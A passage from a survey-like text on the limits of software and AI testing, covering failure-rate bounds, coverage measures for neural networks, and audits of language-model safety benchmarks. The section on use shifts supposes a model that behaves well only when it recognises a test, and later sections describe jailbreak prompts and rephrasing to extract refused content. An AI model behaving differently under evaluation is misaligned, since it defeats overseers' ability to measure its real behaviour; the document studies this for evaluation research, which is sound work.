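| 4,000 | 0.075% | 750 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The figure of 750 is optimistic, because a team that writes 20 tests per requirement is not sampling from real use. Suppose one of the 200 requirements governs half of everything the system does. Its 20 tests could all pass even if the system failed 14% of the time on that half. That is 7% of all use, nearly a hundred times the pooled bound.

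Situations that match no requirement raise the bound more. If 1% of real use falls outside anything the tests could have included, the system might fail in all of those cases, so the bound becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00075, or about 0.0107, and the 750 possible failures become about 10,700. More tests of the same kind would shrink only the second term. The team would also have to estimate the 1% from something other than the matrix.

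Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Suppose the invented car from earlier brakes for an adult on an unlit road but swerves into the next lane. A tester who records only whether it braked will mark the test as passed.

### How few combinations a test suite can try

Some failures depend on a combination of ordinary conditions, such as the clothing and lighting that reversed the Mazda's results.

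Suppose a team describes each road scene by ten attributes, such as lighting, clothing and speed, and gives each attribute five possible values. There are 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so about 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The team could then correctly report 100% pairwise coverage after testing about 0.0005% of the combinations.

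Pairwise testing is a sensible way to use 50 tests, and it would have caught the Mazda's reversal if both attributes were on the list. It is much less likely to catch failures that require a combination of three particular values, because 50 tests can include at most 6,000 of the 15,000 possible combinations.

The statistical bound doesn't depend on the number of combinations. Four thousand random tests would cover at most 0.04% of them and still support the bound of 0.00075, because it limits how often failing combinations come up in use. But if all combinations were equally common, about 7,300 of them could cause a failure without exceeding the bound. Random sampling from real use also includes attributes that nobody thought to put on the grid, in proportion to how often they occur.

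### Estimating how many failures will be of a new type

When a system has failed many times, the Good-Turing method can estimate the chance that its next failure will be of a type not yet seen. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If a company has logged 1,000 failures of a driving system, and 12 types have occurred exactly once, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

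We can treat each of the 1,000 failures in turn as if it had come last. It would have been the first of its type only if no other failure in the log shared that type, which is true of 12 of them.

The method assumes that each failure is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and that future failures will come from the same one. A company changes that distribution when it fixes problems as it finds them or moves its cars to another city. The estimate gives the share of failures, not their severity, so the missing 1.2% could include the worst ones. It also depends on how analysts define failure types. Merging "missed a cyclist" and "missed a scooter" may turn two singletons into none, which lowers the estimate without any change to the car.

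*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method into software testing by comparing testers to ecologists who count species. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, and the "species" might be the parts of the code that each input reaches. If 50 species have each turned up only once in ten million inputs, the next input has about a 5 in a million chance of producing a new species. An error that has not appeared yet would be a new species, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate the remaining risk to a longer campaign, which helps a team decide whether further testing is worth the money.

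The estimate also covers unlisted errors, but only for inputs from the fuzzing tool, and customers may send quite different ones. Applying the idea to a learned system also requires a good definition of species. A simple image network runs the same code on every picture, so testers who counted the code it reaches would find almost nothing new after the first image. They would have to sort the pictures or the network's behaviour into categories, which could be too coarse to separate a reflective jacket from a black one.

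### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Critical equipment on civil aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They then asked how anyone could show that software had met the requirement.

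In one statistical model, an observer who had no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without one. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. For even odds that the program will run for another 10⁹ hours without a failure, the observer would therefore need to have already watched 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

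Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less than it seems to. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Early testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures and leaves those that rarely cause one. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only evidence that it hasn't may be another long run without failure.

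NASA researchers Butler and Finelli independently reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one copy until it fails would take more than 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. The expected time for one copy falls to 1.32 years if the system receives only one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli thought this would rarely help, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check every answer.

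Engineers often hope to improve on these numbers through redundancy, which helps less when the redundant components tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, they both miss one pedestrian in a million. If all the misses come from the hardest 1% of scenes, where each detector independently misses one pedestrian in ten, they both miss one in 10,000. Both 1993 papers cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to inputs that are hard for every version.

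A good record for the development method doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the chance that a method succeeds next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2), if it has succeeded in all n past projects and the observer started with no opinion about it. After ten successes that is 11/12, well short of near-certainty about an aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument nearly 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They thought it still held, but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software marked the answers correctly. The same is true of language models, because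 a developer can run a million prompts fairly cheaply but won't have people read all the answers carefully.

They also recalled their original complaint that DO-178B, the predecessor of the aviation standard described earlier, accepted that nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate and then certified software by another, insufficient method. Defenders of the standard had used the same mathematics to argue that it was right not to ask for a demonstration of 10⁻⁹, since nobody could provide one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

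### Starting from partial confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's observer starts with no opinion, which leaves out what a team has learned from years of analysing its design. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the team use that knowledge without claiming to know more. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

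To see what this buys, suppose the team wants to claim a failure rate of at most b = 0.00075, the bound from the 4,000 tests. Before testing, it is 90% confident (θ = 0.9) that the rate is at most a tenth of that, ε = 0.000075. The worst case that fits this belief has the rate sitting exactly at ε with probability 0.9, and only just above b with probability 0.1. After n passed tests, the team's confidence in its claim is

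θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

This reaches 95% after about 1,100 tests instead of 4,000. If the team had started with only 50% confidence, it would need about 4,400 tests, slightly more than with no stated belief.

So the saving depends on the 90%, which somebody has to justify. A full traceability matrix can't justify it alone, because the 90% also has to cover unlisted failures.

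The Adelard templates discussed earlier, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), include a calculation of this kind for self-driving cars and conclude that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the failure-free miles required to a feasible number. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) is less encouraging. It points out that an assessor may reasonably give some probability to simple protection software having no faults at all, but can't do so for driving software that relies on machine learning. It also extends the method to tests that may not be independent, which matters for cameras because 20 consecutive frames of the same pedestrian may provide little more evidence than one test.

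Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the whole argument to AI. They estimate that conservative Bayesian inference reduces the testing needed by about a factor of ten, which would still leave thousands of years of testing for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A developer can gather some of the remaining evidence in service by bootstrapping, starting with a few units whose safe operation justifies a slightly larger fleet. But the prior confidence has to come from a thorough understanding of how the component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would rather trust the learned component less and guard it with simpler, well-understood systems. This seems right where such guards exist, but as they acknowledge, a guard that has to recognise pedestrians will probably need machine learning too.

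*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes deployment policies that tie each stage to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period. It also cites methods for applying evidence from one software version to the next. Some assume that the new version is an improvement, which is a strong assumption for a retrained network.

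### Rare behaviour in language models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so passing one test is weak evidence even about that prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to predict failures that had not yet appeared. For each prompt they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that looked safe had a small but nonzero probability.

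Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues used a small test set to predict the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a large deployment. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line, so they fitted a line to the ten highest test scores and extended it. They tried this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. With 900 queries, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the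 risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

This improves on counting passes because it can warn a developer even when nothing went wrong in the test set. It still needs a named behaviour and a way to detect it, so it improves the evidence only for rows already in the matrix. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, whereas a popular model may receive billions a day. They also did not study changes in the kind of query.

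In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly gave about 225 safety prompts to four older models, including GPT-4o. Broadwater first sampled each prompt three times, which is close to normal benchmark practice, and found no failures in 82% of prompt-model pairs. Broadwater then took 20 to 100 samples per prompt, depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The models now failed occasionally on some prompts that had looked safe, even at temperature zero. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores.

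The zero-failure bound would have predicted some of this. By that bound, a prompt that passes three times could still have a failure rate of up to 63%. A prompt that fails one time in ten will pass all three samples 73% of the time. If the samples are independent, as the study assumes, three per prompt give a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, so Broadwater goes too far in concluding that shallow testing systematically underestimates how often failures occur. Shallow testing does underestimate the number of prompts that sometimes fail.

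Newer models have the same problem at a lower rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models had to succeed consistently across a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

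Much of that fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ of the time, or about 89%. The lower figure still matters because a user who relies on a model for a chain of simple steps needs all of them to be right. But neither figure measures how often models fail in ordinary use. To concentrate on weak spots, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once. They also built their categories from failures that people had posted on social media. This is a good way to turn unlisted failures into listed ones, although it favours mistakes that are funny or easy to show in a screenshot. Their single-turn format would miss failures that need a long sequence of actions, and auditors have measured such gaps in test suites for AI agents.

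### When use changes, or the model can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the system will meet the same mix of situations in use as in testing. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

A small change in the mix of encounters can have a large effect. Suppose a car always fails to brake for people in reflective clothing at night, but brakes for everyone else, and such people make up 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians it meets. A random sample of 4,000 encounters has a 67% chance of including none of them, in which case the car passes every test. The resulting bound of 0.00075 is correct, because the true failure rate is only 0.0001. If a road maintenance company then buys a fleet, and people in reflective clothing at night rise to 5% of encounters, the same car has a failure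 rate of 0.05, more than 60 times the bound.

Users of language models can cause the shift on purpose. A person who wants forbidden information will rephrase a request until something works, so failures that were rare in testing can become common in that person's queries. Jones and colleagues note this limit on their forecasts. They suggest building test sets from records of earlier use and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities on real queries after release. That would help with gradual changes, but less so when people start using a model for a new kind of task.

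A model that can tell tests from real use may fail at a different rate in service than under test. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them. Only about 400 of the 4,000 passes then count as evidence about real use, and the bound rises from 0.00075 to about 0.0075. If it recognises every test, the passes put no limit on failures in use, however many tests are run. The test results alone can't show which of these cases applies. A developer needs other evidence, such as a comparison of the model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real use. That comparison can find only the failures that a person or monitoring program can recognise.

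## Experiments on traceability and coverage measures

Engineers often judge a set of tests by how complete its trace links are, or by how much of the system the tests reach. Both are easy to count. Researchers have run experiments on whether higher counts are associated with better software or more discovered failures, first for ordinary programs and then for neural networks.

### Trace links and code coverage in ordinary software

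In *Do Developers Benefit from Requirements Traceability When Evolving and Maintaining a Software System?*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 people maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. The participants worked through 461 tasks in all, about half with trace links and half without. They sketched their changes on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they worked 24% faster on average, and their solutions were 50% more correct.

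The effect is large, which makes sense because someone who has to change how a program calculates a discount can follow a link to the right function instead of searching for it. But every task began with a known change, and the links already existed. Mäder and Egyed did not ask anyone to find a missing requirement, so their result is evidence about maintenance, not about whether a list of requirements is complete.

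*Preventing Defects* (Rempel and Mäder, 2017) is an observational study of 24 open-source projects. It measured the completeness of traceability links for four development activities. For three of the four, projects with more complete links had lower defect rates. This may be partly because careful teams both keep good links and write fewer bugs, which a comparison between projects can't fully rule out. The completeness measure also covered only links between items that somebody had recorded.

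The best-known study of code coverage is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014). They assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured each set's effectiveness by how many mutants it detected. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate error, such as a "<" changed to "<=". Larger sets had higher coverage and detected more mutants, but among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than simple ones.

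They still recommended coverage for finding code that no test reaches, but advised against using it as a target. The experiment used mutants, which are errors in existing code, so it could not measure how well tests detect a missing function.

### Neuron coverage, with four units

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units (neurons) that the tests activate, depends on a chosen threshold. Each neuron produces a number for every input and counts as covered if at least one test pushes that number above the threshold. The 2017 paper on DeepXplore, a testing tool, introduced the measure as a counterpart to code coverage.

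Suppose the invented pedestrian detector had only four internal units, with outputs between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Test image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Pedestrian found? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult crossing by day | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Child stepping out by day | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Adult in dark clothes at night | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | Yes |
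| Adult in reflective strips at night | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.05 | No |
| Adult with an umbrella by day | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |

The first image covers units 1 and 3, the second adds unit 2, and the third adds unit 4. Coverage is then 4/4, or 100%, and the team could stop testing. The fourth image is the one the detector gets wrong, but it activates only units that already count as covered.

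A stricter measure, k-multisection coverage, divides each unit's range into bands and counts the bands that tests have reached. With ten bands per unit, there are 40 to cover. The first three images reach 12 of them, or 30%. Adding the reflective strips would raise this to 16, or 40%, but so would adding the umbrella instead, which the detector handles correctly. Each picture reaches four new bands, and the formula doesn't take into account whether the detector's output is correct.

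Real networks have many more units, yet simple neuron coverage can still rise quickly. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cites an experiment by Sun, Huang and Kroening in which about 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%. On LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Sekhon reached 100% with two specially generated inputs and a threshold of zero, and found many more failures afterwards. Coverage doesn't always rise this fast, as ten random inputs gave an average of 30.5% across LeNet-1 and two related networks.

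Sekhon proposed a finer measure, which checks whether the tests have produced every on-off combination of each pair among three units, two in one layer and one in the next. After 550 generated inputs, this measure averaged 31%, against 98.5% for neuron coverage. It is harder to satisfy, but that does not mean it leads testers to failures.

### Does coverage rise with errors, or with more tests?

Early evaluations of these measures mostly relied on adversarial inputs, inputs altered, usually very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers measured the coverage of ordinary images, added the same number of adversarial ones, and found that coverage went up. They took this as a sign that coverage responds to errors, but the test set had also doubled in size, which could have raised coverage by itself.

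Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, tested whether adversarial images raise coverage more than additional ordinary images do. In a first check, 5,000 ordinary images gave an image classifier a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

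They then built test sets of equal size, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, with 500 sets for each combination of network and attack. If coverage reflects adversarial errors, sets with more adversarial inputs should have higher coverage. They made 29 such comparisons across nine pairs of networks and datasets and seven ways of making adversarial inputs. K-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs in one comparison and a negative correlation in 13.

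The most extreme correlation was −0.99, for an attack that blocked out parts of a self-driving network's input images. Test sets with more blocked images almost always had lower coverage, possibly because blocking part of an image removes detail that would otherwise have triggered more varied responses in the network.

The best of the five structural measures, which counted units whose output went above the highest value seen in training, reached a moderate correlation in five of the 29 comparisons. Surprise coverage, a different kind of measure, did better. It calculates how far the network's internal response to an input is from its responses to the training data, divides the range of distances into sections, and counts the sections reached. One version had a moderate to very strong correlation for five of the nine pairs.

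That version was also fragile. A tester has to choose the largest distance that counts, because an extremely surprising picture may be irrelevant, such as a photograph of an apple given to a system that reads road signs. Chen and colleagues had set the limit at the largest distance in the data. When they lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth, one correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 and another from 0.71 to −0.86. Nobody had published guidance on where to set the limit.

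Adversarial inputs are also an odd thing to test for, since most users will never send one. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used unaltered images instead, with four datasets and five networks. They grouped the wrong answers by image features and type of mistake, and counted each group as one fault, because two hundred misread images may all go wrong for the same reason. None of the leading coverage measures correlated with the number of faults a test set revealed.

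A measure of how varied the images were did correlate with faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate, ready-made network to turn each image into a list of numbers describing its features. If V is the table of these numbers, with one row per image, then geometric diversity is the determinant

G = det(V Vᵀ),

which is the squared volume that the rows span. For two images whose rows have length 1 and an angle θ between them, G is sin²θ. It is 1 if the rows are at right angles, about 0.03 if they are 10 degrees apart, and 0 if the images have identical features.

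A tester can calculate this score without running the network under test, which helps when that network belongs to another company. But the score depends on which differences the ready-made network detects. If it barely distinguishes a reflective jacket from a black one, adding the reflective jacket will hardly change the score. Treating each group of similar mistakes as one fault is an assumption, because nobody can count the tested network's faults directly.

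### A measure that can fall when tests are added

By 2023 the leading candidate for a better measure was Neural Coverage (NLC). Yuan and colleagues designed it to meet eight requirements, one of which was to use each unit's continuous output instead of a threshold. For each layer, NLC takes the average size of the covariances between units, which describe how widely the units' outputs vary and how much they vary together. It then adds up the averages for all layers. More varied responses give a higher value.

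Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this is not really a coverage measure, because new tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a unit the values +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Two further tests with the values +5 and −5 bring it down to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5,

although the team has lost nothing by running them.

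Yuan and colleagues' fix was to ignore any test that lowers the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 come first, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If they come last, the program discards them and the value stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and recalculated NLC for each order. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, the lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the gap reached 10.42%.

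NLC also has no upper limit, so "full coverage" has no meaning for it, and a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. In every case Kim and colleagues tried, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the total mostly describes that layer rather than the whole network. They suggest reporting NLC separately for each layer, as coverage tools for ordinary code do for each file.

NLC could still be useful for comparing two sets of tests or for guiding a program that generates them. Kim and colleagues accept the second use and do not dispute the experiment supporting it, but they object to how Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets. Yuan and colleagues ranked 10,000 real images above 10,000 images made by adding random noise to 100 images, because they considered the real images more diverse, and they expected a good measure to reproduce this order. Kim and colleagues reply that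 diversity depends on the observer and that noisy copies can be quite different to a network.

Their counterexample compared the network's average pattern of activity on the two kinds of set. When the 100 starting images came from one cluster of similar pictures, the noisy set was far from the full set. When they chose the 100 at random, the noisy set was about 200 times closer to the full set. This weakens the ranking, but comparing averages is a lenient test, because two sets can have almost the same average activity even if one contains a rare situation, such as a person in reflective clothing, that the other lacks.

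They also tested the idea that tests which cause no errors must be weak. They used 101 deliberately damaged versions of a network, the counterpart of mutants in ordinary code. The original images exposed 44 of these mutants, and the same images with adversarial alterations too slight to change the undamaged network's answers exposed 46. Two extra mutants are enough for a counterexample, but not to show that altered images are generally better. The altered images probably worked because the alterations had moved them closer to the point where the network's answer changes.

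### Transformer language models

Nearly all of this work concerned networks that classify images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried seven measures on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a version of Llama with 7 billion, all small and old by current standards. They treated the outputs of the main components in each layer as units and averaged each output over all the words in a text.

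To separate errors from novelty, the experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and used two altered versions of them. The noisy version had changes, such as a misspelt word, that didn't affect the model's answer, while the adversarial version had similar changes that made the answer wrong. Adding the adversarial texts often raised coverage considerably. For Llama, the share of units driven outside the range seen in training rose from 45% to as much as 67.5%.

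On this measure, the noisy texts raised coverage almost as much as the adversarial texts, by 21.6 percentage points against 22.1 in the group of models that includes Llama. Ren and colleagues put the average advantage of errors over noise at 0.32% in their summary of the finding and 0.28% in the text before it. Averaging the 33 pairs of figures in their table gives about 0.23 percentage points. Whichever figure is right, nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new.

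A few individual results were stronger than the average suggests. With plain neuron coverage and the highest threshold, errors raised coverage in the same group of models by 4.1 points, while noise raised it by 1.9. A measure based on cause and effect between units rose more with errors than with noise in all three types of transformer. The difference was statistically significant each time, although the gains were at most one point. Errors therefore seem to produce some signal. Averaging over every word in a text may have diluted it, since the change that caused the error was often in a single word.

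The measures were much better at detecting repetitive tests. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets padded with slightly altered copies of a few texts. They expected the original set to score highest, then the larger padded set, then the smaller one. For classification tasks, the scores followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations, whereas a random order would match about one time in six. With translation and summarisation included, they report 44 of 56, though their tables contain 55 configurations.

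Kim and colleagues dispute this sort of ranking, so it is safer to read the result as agreement with one reasonable idea of diversity. The third experiment depends less on that idea. It compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage rose at both steps in 30 of 33 configurations. In two of the three exceptions, it was already about 100% before the second category was added, so it had no room to rise.

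A team with many test prompts can use low coverage as a warning that the prompts are too similar, even if nobody has sorted them by topic. Low coverage won't show which topic is missing.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for failures. A program made 10,000 altered versions from 1,000 texts by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words.

| How the program chose texts to alter | Altered texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
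| --- | --- |
| At random | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by units outside their training range | 1,815 |
| Guided by units above their training range | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three measures | 2,045 |

The study's best result is a gain of 4.56 percentage points, as its abstract reports. The introduction gives 3.35%, which the results do not support. The combined method found 29% more errors than random changes did, so the abstract's "slightly" somewhat understates the gain. Neuron coverage alone added 0.15 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with samples of this size.

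The gain may not all come from coverage. When an altered text raised coverage, the guided program put it back in the queue and altered it again, whereas the random method, as Ren and colleagues describe it, worked from the starting texts. A text altered several times is more likely to confuse a model, whatever the reason for choosing it. Using three measures also gave each text three chances to return to the queue. A control that returned texts at random, equally often, would have shown whether all of the gain came from coverage.

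### RACC and the choice of what to cover

If most of a language model's internal activity is unrelated to safety, one option is to measure only the safety-related part. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *RACC* for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it was trained to refuse. They start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from the categories a tester cares about. For each prompt, they record the model's internal state in the middle layers. They then use principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which these states vary most.

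A new prompt x then gets a score for each direction. If h(x) is the model's internal state, μ the average state over the calibration set and vⱼ the direction, the score is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ).

Six measures summarise the scores for a whole set of tests. The simplest is the share of directions on which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. Another counts the directions that were among the strongest for some prompt, and a third counts the levels of intensity that the prompts reached. The other three deal with combinations. One counts pairs of directions that the same prompt activates, and another counts how many of 32 clusters of calibration prompts the tests have visited. The last detects prompts that lie far from every cluster centre, where the model's training may be less clear about what to refuse.

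Wei and colleagues started with a plain set of harmful prompts, added different kinds of material, and recorded how much the average score changed. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters and two public collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench.

| Added to the plain set | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
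| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Rewordings of prompts already in the set | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Prompts that succeeded as jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

As the first row shows, harmless prompts raised the neuron measures more than anything else did, even though they are useless for this kind of test. A team that chose its tests by neuron coverage could therefore raise its score by filling its safety suite with recipes and homework questions. Wei and colleagues tried something close to this by ranking batches from a pool in which half the prompts were useless. In the top half of the ranking for SorryBench, 70% of the prompts were valid with RACC and 25% with the neuron measures. Picking at random would have given about 50%.

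RACC is worse at distinguishing successful jailbreaks from failed ones. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised the score by 7.67%, compared with 5.82% for other harmful prompts. For Vicuna, one of the three models, the figures were 7.63% and 7.62%. This small difference resembles the one Ren and colleagues found between errors and noise, although RACC showed a larger difference on ORBench. RACC still helped find successful attacks sooner in a pool where 70% of attempts had failed. After half the batches, it had selected about 110 successes on average, compared with 89 for the neuron measures.

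The most useful experiment for unlisted failures is one Wei and colleagues ran to show that RACC responds to meaning. They calibrated it on only two categories of harm, then scored three test sets, each with 100 prompts from two categories. The first set covered the calibration categories. The score fell by 10.13% when one category was different and by 25.10% when both were.

They count this as a success, and for their purpose it is, but it also means that RACC measures coverage of harms that somebody chose. A tester using it to choose among the three sets would have picked the one on familiar topics over the one that explored new ones. The calibration set has the same weakness as the list of requirements in a traceability matrix, but the weakness is harder to see because the list takes the form of 64 directions inside a model. The fall was only a quarter, so prompts on other harms still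 received much of the credit. This may be because different harms share some directions, or because some directions reflect ordinary features of a prompt, such as its wording. The method derives these directions from differences among harmful prompts, without comparing them with harmless ones at that stage.

With the default settings, two of the six measures were also close to 100% for one model, Qwen, before anything was added to the plain set. Neuron coverage had the same problem. Wei and colleagues' method of setting the thresholds from the calibration data may help. The benchmark labels are another difficulty. The prompt that raised the measure of paired directions most came from a collection of supposedly toxic prompts, but it was a harmless question about how user data is protected.

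The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The method requires access to a model's internal states, so the developer of a frontier model could use it, but not an outside auditor with only a chat window.

### Failures that start from a known answer

Most of these experiments test whether a measure rises with adversarial errors. A program makes an adversarial input by taking an example with a recorded correct answer and changing it, in a way that keeps that answer correct, until the model gets it wrong. Every failure found this way therefore breaks a requirement that somebody has already written, such as "classify this review as positive".

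A strong correlation would still let a team use coverage to find weak spots in the rows it has, perhaps before paying people to label more data. It would also make 100% coverage a better reason to believe that those rows hold in untested cases. The results so far give little support even for such a correlation, except when a method combines several measures or concentrates on one kind of harm.

It would not show that the measure can lead testers to a missing row. The measure could do that only if high coverage were hard to reach without testing the missing situation. In the invented detector, this would happen if one unit responded only to reflective strips on a person. The team would see that no test had activated the unit and could investigate. But if the unit also responds to road signs, an ordinary street scene will activate it, and the coverage count will not show the gap. Networks commonly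 reuse units in this way, so an uncovered unit will, at best, occasionally help testers find a missing situation.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures against a wider range of faults, ideally real ones that developers have met while building networks. They note that no comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet, and suggest using deliberately damaged networks in the meantime. This would be a fairer test than adversarial inputs alone. Whoever damages the networks would still have to choose which kinds of damage to include, and a developer who wanted evidence about unlisted failures would need to keep some of those kinds secret from the measure's designers.

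## Audits of safety test suites for language models

Developers check the safety of language models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a method for scoring the results. A good score, like a full matrix, does not show how much the tests left out. The coverage measures in the previous section are meant to estimate this from the model's internals. Several teams have instead audited the test suites themselves, or the written rules behind them.

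Safety benchmarks do not agree well with each other. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a command line. They found that types of risk were often tested less deeply than the number of benchmarks would suggest. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was only 0.10, on a scale where 1 means all the rankings match and four random rankings average 0.25. The four benchmarks covered three types of risk, so the disagreement may reflect real differences in how a model handles each type. In that case, a developer can infer little from a pass on one benchmark about how the model would do on the others. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, which few researchers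 measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks of all kinds, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How SafeAudit looks for gaps

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much a benchmark misses. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied neuron coverage.) Their method, SafeAudit, starts from the tools available to an agent in one environment, such as an email account. A language model lists workflows that use those tools and, for each workflow, a step where it could go wrong.

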